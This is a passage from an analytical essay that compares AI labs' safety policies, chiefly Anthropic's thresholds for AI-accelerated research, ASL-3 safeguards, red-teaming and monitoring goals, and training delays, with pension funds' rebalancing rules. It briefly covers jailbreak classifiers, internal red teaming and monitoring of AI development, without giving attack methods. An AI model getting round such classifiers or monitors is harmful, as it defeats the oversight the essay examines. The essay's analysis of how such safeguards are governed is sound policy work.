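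The researchers would have to speed up by more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and computing power for experiments contribute equally to new discoveries, so tripling the pace of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that AI must have multiplied labour by 4 to 9 to double the overall pace at first, and by perhaps 10 to keep it doubled, because the easiest discoveries are made first. In informal polls that October, Anthropic's staff reported that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster. That loose measure is compatible with AI progressing at only about twice its old pace.

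Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 on 24 February 2026. On 2 April, in version 3.1, it changed how it would determine whether its models had met the automated research threshold. It described the revisions in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications, but acknowledged that this change was partly substantive, to bring the wording closer to what it had meant.

On 8 July, in version 3.4, Anthropic revised the threshold again to address a question that had come up in discussion. Suppose good ideas are getting harder to find, so that without AI the yearly gain would have dropped from ninefold to threefold, but with AI it stays at ninefold. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, since two years of threefold gains multiply to ninefold, yet an outside observer would see no acceleration. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold. It wants to detect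 the start of a process in which AI improves AI faster and faster, and if AI is only offsetting a slowdown elsewhere, the trend could well continue at a steady pace. The company added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### An estimate of 1.97 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic published its next risk report in August. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its own products and systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast.

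METR read a private version of the report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true value exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed the public better than "less than two". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had also concluded that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low.

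A shortfall of 0.03 is not meaningful when the uncertainty is so much larger. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the mid-July models had not crossed the threshold, though METR considered a crossing plausible. Someone who read only the public wording would not have known how close the judgement was.

In November, METR published a broader study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. The part that outsiders can follow uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores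 from many tests into one number. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) traces how estimates of the acceleration had risen over the preceding weeks.

| Source of the estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, late September | At least 1.5 |
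| Anthropic's later documentation for a Haiku model | About 1.7 |
| METR's main analysis of the index, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 (interval of 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's analysis of the index under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement for October | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

These figures do not all measure the same thing, so the table can't show exactly when Anthropic passed 2. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also understates the uncertainty, because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumption about how question difficulty varies, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those versions fitted the data about equally well.

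The choice of baseline also affects the answer. Anthropic went through a relatively slow period before late 2025, which may make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Anthropic's policy uses the fastest extended progress the company has seen without much help from AI as its baseline, while METR used a different comparison period.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the increase, and estimated that by October AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of it. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI contributed 80 percent of the rise, the pace without AI would have been 1.2, so AI would have made progress 1.67 times as fast. Anthropic's wording also requires a doubling relative to the pace expected without AI, so on a strict reading METR's central figures fall short. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, compared the new pace with the fastest sustained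 pace before AI contributed much, and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. People who agree on every measurement could therefore still disagree about whether the threshold was crossed, depending on which baseline they use.

### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The filing contained the first version of its prospectus, in which Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.

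In an amendment on 2 November, the company added that this had already happened, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubled progress. METR published its findings three days later. On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its new Claude Mythos 5.2 model that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day it filed a second amendment, saying that it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

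As Zinner points out, the statements of 9 and 10 November can both be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Allowing for expectations makes sense because test scores lag behind the work they measure. By the time tests of a new model show that progress has sped up, the faster research that produced it is already over. Investors don't have this problem because a portfolio's weights are current whenever the market is open.

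But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. The policy already referred to expectations when the company wrote its August report. If Anthropic privately thought then that it might already have passed 2, an outsider would want to know whether it also expected to pass 2 soon, and if so, why it waited until November to declare the threshold met.

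### Refinement or retreat

Karnofsky's essay gives the most direct account of how it feels to make these judgements inside a company. Under the old policy, if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky thought this would be extremely damaging to the company and bring the public little benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be strong enough, but he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls.

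The admission of pressure is credible because it reflects poorly on the company, although it also supports the looser policy that Karnofsky was defending. His assurance about the results deserves less weight, because a person under pressure is badly placed to tell whether it has affected their judgement, and a slightly generous reading of ambiguous evidence would have seemed reasonable to everyone involved.

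The history of the automated research threshold supports two accounts. In the more favourable one, Anthropic was trying to define something nobody had measured before and found gaps in its wording as it went. Its reason for the July change is sound whatever the company's interests, because offsetting a slowdown is different from setting off runaway progress. Anthropic also listed each change publicly and later declared the threshold met under its own definition. If it had only wanted to avoid that declaration, it could have cited the uncertainty for months longer.

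The less favourable account begins with Anthropic revising the definition twice in under five months as its estimates approached the threshold. The July change ruled out one way of meeting the threshold, and took effect a week before the date on which METR thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed it. The threshold was meant to constrain Anthropic, which proposed the revisions itself. By November, declaring the threshold met was far less of a burden on Anthropic than it would have been under the earlier policy, because the company had removed the commitment to pause.

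Anthropic faced conflicting commercial pressures in November. It had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which gave it strong reasons not to slow down. It was also preparing a share sale worth $58 billion to $64 billion at the prices in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A dangerous acceleration would alarm some buyers, but others would see it as a sign of better products to come. US law also makes companies liable for misleading statements in such filings, so Anthropic had a reason not to understate the acceleration there.

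On the available evidence, the July change looks like a genuine clarification that also happened to suit the company. Karnofsky expected honesty about risk to become easier once an unwelcome conclusion had less severe consequences, and the November declaration fits that prediction. But the evidence for acceleration had also become stronger by then, so a single case can't show whether the milder consequences or the stronger evidence led to the declaration. Anthropic could make such cases easier to judge by publishing, with each new definition, an assessment of its current models under both the old and new wording.

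### Acting before the estimate reaches the line

Measurement error would be a problem even if nobody felt any pressure. Suppose a company's estimates of its acceleration are right on average but have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.4. An error of that size may be optimistic, but it roughly fits METR's view that 1.3 or 3 would not have been surprising when its best guess was 2. The company could wait to respond until its estimate reaches the threshold of 2.0, or it could respond at a lower action line.

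If the true value is exactly 2.0, half of all estimates will fall below it, so a company that waits for an estimate of 2.0 will miss the crossing half the time. With an action line at 1.5, it will miss only when the estimate is at least 0.5 (1.25 standard deviations) too low, which happens about 11 percent of the time. But the lower line causes more false alarms when the true value is well short of the threshold. At a true value of 1.2, an estimate at least 0.3 too high will set one off, which happens about 23 percent of the time.

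| Action line | Missed crossings (true value 2.0) | False alarms (true value 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 50% | 2% |
| 1.75 | 27% | 8% |
| 1.5 | 11% | 23% |
| 1.25 | 3% | 45% |

An investor who narrows a rebalancing band also gets more false alarms and less delay, but real price movements set off those alarms. A lab can get false alarms even if the true value never changes, because the estimate contains error.

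Where to put the line depends on how costly each mistake is and how likely the two situations are. Suppose that 1.2 and 2.0 are the only possible true values, that a missed crossing costs *R* times as much as a false alarm, and that 2.0 is *q* times as likely as 1.2. The line with the lowest expected cost is then

1.6 − ln(*Rq*)/5.

If both values are equally likely and both mistakes equally bad, the best action line is 1.6. If missing a crossing is ten times as bad as a false alarm but the lower value is six times as likely, the best line is 1.5. Waiting for an estimate of 2.0 would be best only if *Rq* were about 0.14. With the two values equally likely, that would mean a false alarm was more than seven times as bad as a missed crossing. Few people who worry about runaway AI progress would accept that, so a company that treats 2.0 as both the danger level and the action line has probably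 set the action line too high.

The pressure Karnofsky describes would make missed crossings more common. If it lowered every estimate by 0.2, only half a standard deviation, a company waiting for 2.0 would miss the crossing 69 percent of the time. With a line at 1.5, the same bias would raise missed crossings from 11 to 23 percent. An outsider who saw one estimate of 1.8 couldn't tell this bias from ordinary error. A lower action line therefore gives some protection against biased estimates, provided the company doesn't lower its estimates further to stay below the new line.

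Checking more often reduces the delay but adds false alarms. If the true value is 1.2 and the action line is 1.5, a company that made four independent checks a year would have at least one false alarm in 64 percent of years. With the action line at 2.0, it would have one in 9 percent of years. The drafter therefore has to decide how often to check and where to set the action line together.

Better measurement lowers both error rates. If a second, equally accurate evaluator made an independent estimate and the company averaged the two, the standard deviation would fall from 0.4 to about 0.28. With a line at 1.5, the company would then miss 4 percent of crossings and have false alarms 14 percent of the time. METR's work was less independent than this. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but it relied on Anthropic's records and interviews with Anthropic staff, and did not ask to try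 the unreleased models itself. An error in those records could mislead both organisations in the same direction. An outside evaluator is still useful because it can correct a biased interpretation of the data, even when it can't correct the data.

A company can tolerate more false alarms if the early response is undemanding. Under the original RSP, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would have automatically triggered stricter safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", at which the company would test the model further and speed up its preparation of stronger safeguards. It did so because it had decided that those abilities did not justify the stricter safeguards, but the same arrangement would suit an action line at 1.5. In version 3.4, Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for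 automated research, with less demanding safeguards attached, but it does not set any.

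## Fixing the required response and what it costs

Once a company accepts that a model has met a threshold, it still has to carry out the response its policy requires. If the response is vague, almost anything will count as compliance. If it is expensive, managers have a reason to reopen the finding that the model met the threshold. If nobody has prepared it, the company may be unable to carry it out in time.

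Cost can stop a company from carrying out a required response even when the response is clearly worth it. In the earlier example of a release decision, the person under pressure counted only 60 of a harm of 100. That person would accept a safeguard that prevents the harm at a cost of 50 but refuse one that costs 70, although both are worth having. If the company has already spent 30 of the 70 on research and equipment, only 40 remains to be spent on the day, and the same person accepts the safeguard. Preparation therefore makes the company more likely to follow its rule, even if no one becomes more conscientious.

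### Keeping something in reserve

An investor can follow a rule to buy shares after a crash only if it has money available to buy them. CalPERS, which invests the pensions of California's public employees, ran into this problem in 2008 and 2009. Like many large pension funds, it had promised money to private equity and property funds, whose managers ask for it in instalments as they find investments. An investor who doesn't pay can forfeit part of its stake. In October 2008 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that CalPERS was selling shares in a falling market to raise cash for these commitments.

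Assets at the pension fund CalPERS fell from about $260 billion in the autumn of 2007 to about $160 billion in March 2009. US shares then rose by about two-thirds in twelve months, and the fund missed the recovery on any shares it had sold and not bought back.

This can happen to an investor with a sensible policy. An invented fund, for example, starts on target with 50 in shares, 20 in bonds and cash, and 30 in private assets. Shares fall 40 percent, but appraisers have not yet marked down the private assets. The managers of the private assets then call for 10, and pensions cost another 4. The fund pays both from its bonds and cash, and its total value is now 76.

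| | Target share | Target amount | Actual amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 50% | 38.0 | 30 |
| Bonds and cash | 20% | 15.2 | 6 |
| Private assets | 30% | 22.8 | 40 |

The rebalancing rule requires the fund to buy 8 of shares. But the fund is also 9.2 short in bonds and cash, and its whole surplus is in private assets that it can't sell quickly. If it needs to rebuild its cash for the next capital calls and pension payments, it has to sell shares when the rule requires it to buy them. The drafter should have added up all the payments that could fall due in the same crisis and required the fund to hold enough liquid assets to cover them and the rebalancing purchase.

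An AI company's reserve would include engineers it can reassign, spare computing capacity, customer contracts that allow for a late launch, and enough money to operate without revenue from the delayed model. Anthropic's commitment to buy $895.4 billion of computing resembles CalPERS's promises to its private partners, since much of that money will presumably fall due whether or not the company has a new model to sell. A company whose safety policy provides for delay should therefore state in the policy how long a delay it could sustain.

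### Small steps that last

Reserves help with a large response that comes all at once. Dividing a response up is another way to make it affordable. The economists Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi tested this approach on retirement saving in *Save More Tomorrow* (2004).

At a mid-sized American manufacturer in 1998, an adviser met 286 employees and recommended that they save more immediately. Seventy-nine agreed. The adviser offered the other 207 a plan in which they agreed now to raise their contributions by 3 percentage points of pay at each future pay rise, up to a limit, and could leave at any time. Of the 207, 162 (78 percent) joined, and 80 percent of those who joined were still in the plan after four pay rises. Their average saving rate rose from 3.5 percent to 13.6 percent in 40 months. The rate for the 79 who took the original advice jumped from 4.4 percent to about 9 percent and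 stayed there.

The plan works because its members' take-home pay never falls. Someone who earns 100 and saves 3.5 percent keeps 96.5 before tax. After a 3.5 percent pay rise and the first 3-point step, they save 6.5 percent of 103.5 and keep 96.8. Each step also happens automatically, so a member who is tempted to save less has to act to stop it.

The employees chose which plan to join, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment. Later evidence on automatic increases is less encouraging. Choi, Laibson and colleagues studied nine US retirement plans in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024) and estimated that making such increases the default raised long-run saving by only 0.3 percent of income. Many employees opted out of the increases, and many who changed jobs withdrew their savings. Members of the 1998 plan had signed up for it, which may be why more of them stayed.

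Gradual steps suit some safeguards better than others. A saver who stops halfway still has half the extra savings, but a company that has fixed half the weaknesses in its network may be nearly as easy to break into as before. A company might also develop a dangerous model well before a 40-month schedule ends.

### The price of being predictable

A specific response is easier to check but also easier for others to anticipate. Traders who see a fund's rebalancing sales coming can sell first and buy back afterwards. *The Unintended Consequences of Rebalancing* (Harvey, Mazzoleni and Melone, 2025) found that when large institutions rebalance out of shares, they lower share returns by 0.17 percent over the next day. A fund that sells $1 billion of shares at a price 0.17 percent lower loses $1.7 million. The paper estimated that current rebalancing practices cost investors a total of about $16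 billion a year, or $200 per US household.

Harvey and colleagues still regard rebalancing as a fundamental tool but object to how mechanically funds do it. A fund can keep the obligation to rebalance while spreading its trades over several days or varying the dates.

The people most likely to exploit an AI company's predictable response are attackers and its own staff. An attacker who knows exactly what a filter blocks can work around it. Partly for that reason, Anthropic redacts the public version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. All full-time employees, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the full text, according to Anthropic (2026). Staff can exploit a rule by following its wording but not its purpose. Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expects them to do this when they have to build a safeguard that seems unreasonable to them.

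Secrecy does more harm at a lab than at a pension fund, though. Nobody outside a fund needs to know when it will trade, but regulators and the public can't rely on a lab's safeguard if they have never heard of it. It is sensible for a lab to publish its duty and the standard it must meet, and to withhold only details that would help someone defeat the safeguard.

### ASL-3, a response that was ready

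The safeguards that Anthropic switched on in May 2025 are the best example so far of a lab carrying out a response it had prepared. At the time, its policy grouped protections into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, had one standard for preventing misuse of a model and another for preventing theft of its weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to run the model.

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding description of its plans. These included classifiers and user vetting, which remain in the current policy, as well as having other models review conversations afterwards and responding quickly to new jailbreaks (ways of getting around a model's restrictions). It activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. Because the protections already existed, the company could act when it was merely unable to show that the risk was low. That would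 have been much harder if the policy had required it to stop releasing models while it developed the protections.

Karnofsky calls the result on jailbreaks a partial success. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks for the most dangerous biological and chemical uses better than they would have without something very much like the policy. Researchers prioritized the new classifiers largely because of the policy. Much of the remaining work was coordination. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the product without making it slow or expensive. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and partners who sold the models on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers. These people had different managers and priorities, and some disagreed about what was dangerous. A public goal that the leadership supported gave them a reason to cooperate. But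 Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the energy it took.

He considers the record on security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security staff and to limit how fast data could leave the systems that store its model weights. The weights are a very large file, so the limit gives the company time to notice a theft. But he worries that focusing on a few conspicuous measures drew effort away from the many small, dull fixes that protect against most kinds of attack.

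Staff also disagreed about what the security standard required. Some thought it required protection against technically sophisticated employees with authorised access to the weights, which Karnofsky says would have been unrealistic in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met even without the limits on data leaving its systems. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the activation, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the standard. The footnote had previously excluded only those compromised by a state. The new wording may well have been more realistic. But a company that leaves a response vague has to decide what it means just as the response is due, when the less demanding reading is most attractive.

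Everyone could see whether a known jailbreak still worked, but "ASL-3 security" meant different things to different people, which supports the case for specific responses. Karnofsky helped direct the work he is judging, and nobody can observe how Anthropic would have behaved without the policy. His mixed verdict is still more informative than a company announcement would be, because he gives the policy less credit than he could have.

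### Targets that are ambitious but achievable

Karnofsky concludes from this experience that a target motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when trying to beat his own best time than when trying to beat the world record.

The next levels of the old policy were extremely hard to meet. People generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of needing it within two years. RAND, an American research institute, describes the highest security level on its scale as currently impossible. Karnofsky says that staff did not feel the urgency about these levels that they had felt about ASL-3. They could either try measures that were unlikely to work or make ordinary improvements and hope the deadline was not close.

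The objection is that what a company can achieve may be much less than what would make its models safe. The old policy based the required protections on the danger. Under the new approach, Anthropic asks the people who would do the work whether they think it is feasible. An investment policy statement bases its risk limits on what the client can bear, as with the Jensens' limit of a 33 percent loss. That limit would be worthless if it were based on whatever loss their adviser found easy to avoid.

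Save More Tomorrow suggests a way to combine the two, since employees took easy steps towards a savings rate that would have seemed impossible at the start. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations could serve as the demanding long-term goal, but in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) even the nearer goals in the Roadmap are "not hard commitments". The company promises to grade its progress publicly and to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it.

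The record so far is short. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) has an entry on testing by an internal "red team", which attacks the company's own safeguards.

| Goal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Launch experimental "moonshot" security projects | Met by 2 April 2026, when work had begun on two |
| Write an internal report on how data retention could improve safeguards | Met on 29 March 2026; Anthropic then decided not to set a follow-up goal |
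| Finish the first phase of the moonshot projects | Moved in May from 15 May to 30 September 2026 |
| Find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all outside bounty hunters combined | Due 1 January 2027; met on 6 October 2026 |

Starting two projects and writing a report are modest achievements. The red-teaming goal was harder, as Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" in reaching it. Anthropic built an automated system and compared its results with those of the bounty programmes it had run on its biological weapons classifiers between April and September. Finishing nearly three months early could mean that the team worked well or that the target was too low. Anthropic said it had moved people from the delayed project to broader security improvements that would do more good. Its own rules allow a delay for that reason, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from an ordinary missed deadline.

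A better test is whether the goals are met before the danger arrives. In the May 2026 Roadmap, Anthropic thought its models might automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, and it expected to have met most of its goals by then. The Roadmap set 1 January 2027 as the date for comprehensive monitoring of Anthropic's internal AI development and for automated investigation of attacks, and 1 July 2027 for the broad security improvements. Anthropic declared the threshold for automated research met on 10 November 2026, more than seven weeks before the first date and nearly eight months before the second.

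Anthropic based its finding on future models, so it may complete some of this work before they exist. An impossible target wouldn't have produced the safeguards any sooner. But achievable targets follow the company's timetable, and models could become dangerous before the safeguards are ready. A policy built on such targets needs a rule for that case. The obvious candidate is delay, but Anthropic no longer promises to delay unilaterally.

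### OpenAI's 20 percent

OpenAI's best-known promise of resources for safety seemed achievable and specific at first. In July 2023 the company announced a "superalignment" team, led by co-founder Ilya Sutskever and researcher Jan Leike, to research how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

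Both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests, although the team never came close to using its 20 percent. They also said OpenAI had never made clear how it would calculate the figure. The account relies heavily on anonymous sources, but OpenAI published no numbers that could have refuted it.

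The pledge was like a target allocation in an investment policy statement, but OpenAI published none of the terms needed to carry it out. An investor who promises to hold 20 percent in bonds specifies what the percentage is of, how often someone will measure it, and what trades will follow if the share is too low.

The size of the pledge depends heavily on which total the 20 percent is taken from. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, so that the team was due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. Suppose the company then used 25 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that. The team's share would fall from 20 percent in the first year to 10, 5 and then 2.5 percent, and OpenAI would still have kept its pledge. A reader who took the pledge to mean 20 percent of all the computing OpenAI used over the four years would have expected 75 units rather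 than 20.

A rebalancing clause could have required OpenAI to report the safety team's share of computing capacity every quarter and, if it fell below 15 percent, to give the team first claim on new capacity. As in Save More Tomorrow, the company could have promised the team a share of growth instead of asking other teams to give up chips they were already using. If a safety team starts with 5 units out of 100 and receives a fifth of all additions, it has 12.5 percent after the company's capacity doubles and about 16 percent after it doubles again. The other teams' supply also grows, from 95 units to 175 and then 335.

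Such a clause would have let anyone check whether OpenAI was keeping its promise, though not whether the research was good. A team that has to use up its quota may run wasteful experiments, and some valuable safety work needs people more than chips. But computing is one of the few safety inputs that a company can count as precisely as a custodian bank counts bonds, so the lack of any published measurement is hard to excuse on technical grounds.

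### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

Anthropic's most recent steps put a date or a number of days on two of its responses. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down so that work on the risks could catch up (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei 2026). In a second essay on 30 November, he proposed legislation and described what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei 2026).

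Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It did so mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

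The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse. Amodei said the classifiers were not yet at the standard "that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had separately limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it tested the model further and strengthened its monitoring.

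As an experiment, Anthropic introduced a waiting period to slow the loop in which each model helps build a better one. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated how much time these steps would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's model for a separate calculation about superintelligence, so the two sets of figures are not independent.

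| Step | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

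The six-week pretraining delay gains so little because the rest of Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks the modeled effect is somewhat too low. The 14-day wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The figures for the wait assume that Anthropic maintains it throughout the period in which AI automates research.

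Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His remark is compatible with the estimate of two to three days, because a step can set Anthropic back substantially against its rivals and hardly change when dangerous models will exist. The estimate also covers only the days gained and leaves out the delay's main purpose, which is better security when the training starts. The estimate is a stronger criticism of the waiting period, which exists to slow things down.

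Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait wholly inadequate, even on the optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six such waits total at most 84 days. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two", but in these models neither the current wait nor a 60-day one gains close to that much time. This again shows the weakness of achievable targets. Anthropic can certainly wait 14 days, and Lifland sees some value in practising, but the number seems to be based on what the company could easily bear.

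The cost to Anthropic seems to have been bearable. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's trading in a company listed for less than two weeks can't show that investors welcomed the delay, but they clearly didn't regard it as a disaster.

### Rule or discretion

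No published rule appears to have required Anthropic to delay the training. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic "recently decided" to require better alignment and security than it then had, and therefore postponed the training. The company chose the standard and the response together, after it knew that it fell short. In its policy, the company says it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even where no commitment applies, which permits such a delay without requiring one.

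The declaration of 10 November doesn't seem to have been the trigger, although it came in the same month. Anthropic's plans for that threshold don't include postponing training, and Zinner notes that the company was still "evaluating the implications" of having met it. The policy would require a delay if Anthropic were clearly ahead, and Amodei's description of a close race suggests that he didn't think it was. Anthropic was also still working on a general approach to the speed of development. In its October Roadmap, it promised a policy framework on the subject by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

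The halt to releases is closer to applying a rule. Anthropic had already committed to classifiers at least as strong as its first ones, and it held new models back because the classifiers weren't good enough. But the company decided what counted as good enough based on its current view of what more capable models need.

The waiting period also came from discretion, but it is now a rule, and in form it is the closest thing in Anthropic's safety practice to a rebalancing clause. It has a trigger (the end of training), a required response (keeping the model out of capabilities research) and a numerical duration. Someone still has to decide whether a model "advances the frontier", when its training has finished, and what counts as capabilities research, since much safety research also helps make models more capable. The rule is also an experiment with no announced end date, so it would be easy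 to drop.

Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe a policy like the RSP would lead any frontier company to slow down significantly on its own. The November delay doesn't contradict him, since the policy didn't cause it and people disagree about whether it was significant. Earlier planning may still have made the decision to delay easier. The broad security improvements had been on the Roadmap for months, so the staff Anthropic reassigned presumably had a list of things to fix.

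Anthropic's managers were more careful than their rules required, which is a fair point in favor of discretion. But they were in a good position to be careful, because Anthropic had one of the best models on the market and raised $81 billion in a share sale the same month. CalPERS, too, could have bought shares comfortably before it needed the cash. A binding rule matters most when a company is short of money and behind a rival, and Anthropic's behavior in November 2026 is no evidence of how it would act then. Anthropic could make its next decision less discretionary if, before January, it published the security and alignment standard it must meet to begin the postponed training.

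## Assigning who acts and who can overrule

The executives who delayed Anthropic's next model in November 2026 stood to gain from going ahead with it. Finance has three ways to assign such a decision, which differ in how far they remove it from the person under pressure. Investors can enforce their own rules on themselves, an owner can set a rule for a separate manager to carry out, or a fund can trade automatically.

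The Jensens, a fictional couple in CFA Institute's guide, have to enforce their own policy, because their adviser can't rebalance until the family agrees. The written policy still helps, because the family would have to explain to the adviser why it was ignoring its own rule.

### Norway's division of labour

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, which invests the state's oil and gas revenue abroad, separates the people who set its investment rules from the people who trade. Parliament passed the law that governs the fund and debates a government report on it every year. The finance ministry acts as the owner, writes the investment mandate, and takes major changes to parliament, such as a change in the share of the fund held in equities. The central bank, Norges Bank, manages the money through its investment arm.

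The ministry rebalances a benchmark, a hypothetical portfolio it uses to judge the manager. The benchmark's target for shares has been 70 percent since a 2017 decision to raise it. When the ministry published its rebalancing rule in 2012, the weight of shares could move 4 percentage points either side of the target, and the ministry later narrowed this band to 2. If the weight is outside the band at the end of a month, the benchmark returns to its target. The manager then has to follow, but it can choose how to trade and can differ from the benchmark within a limit.

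This lets the ministry see when the manager has refused to buy. Suppose the benchmark returns to 70 percent in shares but a nervous manager stays at 65. If shares then beat bonds by 20 percentage points, the manager falls 1 point behind the benchmark, and the ministry can see why. If the manager buys as instructed and shares keep falling, the loss results from a decision by the ministry and parliament. The manager's top executives also receive fixed salaries, so they have no bonus to lose.

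In 2008 the fund lost 23.3 percent, or 633 billion kroner (about $90 billion at the time). Shares made up about 47 percent of the fund at the start of the year and lost 41 percent of their value, while its bonds hardly changed in value. Without any trading or new money, shares would have shrunk to about 35 percent of the fund. They ended the year at about 50 percent because the manager bought shares throughout the crash. In 2009 the fund gained 25.6 percent, or 613 billion kroner.

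That record is better evidence for the division of roles than for the band. Norway had decided in 2007 to raise its target for shares from 40 to 60 percent, and most of the buying was done to reach that target. The fund also received 384 billion kroner of new oil money in 2008, so it could buy shares without first selling much else. CalPERS, by contrast, had to raise cash in the same months.

The crash of 2020 tested the band more directly. Shares were 70.8 percent of the fund at the end of 2019 and lost 21.1 percent in the first quarter. Price changes alone would have reduced their weight to 65.4 percent, and the fund reported 65.3 percent at the end of March, which was outside either version of the band. The manager had therefore made few net purchases by then, as we should expect under a month-end rule in a crash that lasted under five weeks. Yngve Slyngstad, then the fund's chief executive,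 said in late March that it would have to buy shares to get back to 70 percent. Shares reached 69.6 percent by the end of June, partly because prices had risen. The government withdrew about 300 billion kroner that year, so this time the manager had to rebalance while money was flowing out.

Andrew Ang, a finance professor, and Knut Kjaer, the first head of the fund's manager, drew a general argument from cases like this in *Investing for the Long Run* (2011). Investors with long horizons have an advantage because they can wait out a crash and buy what others have to sell. Ang and Kjaer think investors lose this advantage mainly by buying when markets rise and selling when they fall, and by letting the interests of owners and managers diverge. The second mistake can lead to the first, because a manager who expects the owner to lose patience will sell in a crash to keep the job. The owner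 therefore needs to commit to buying in a crash before one happens.

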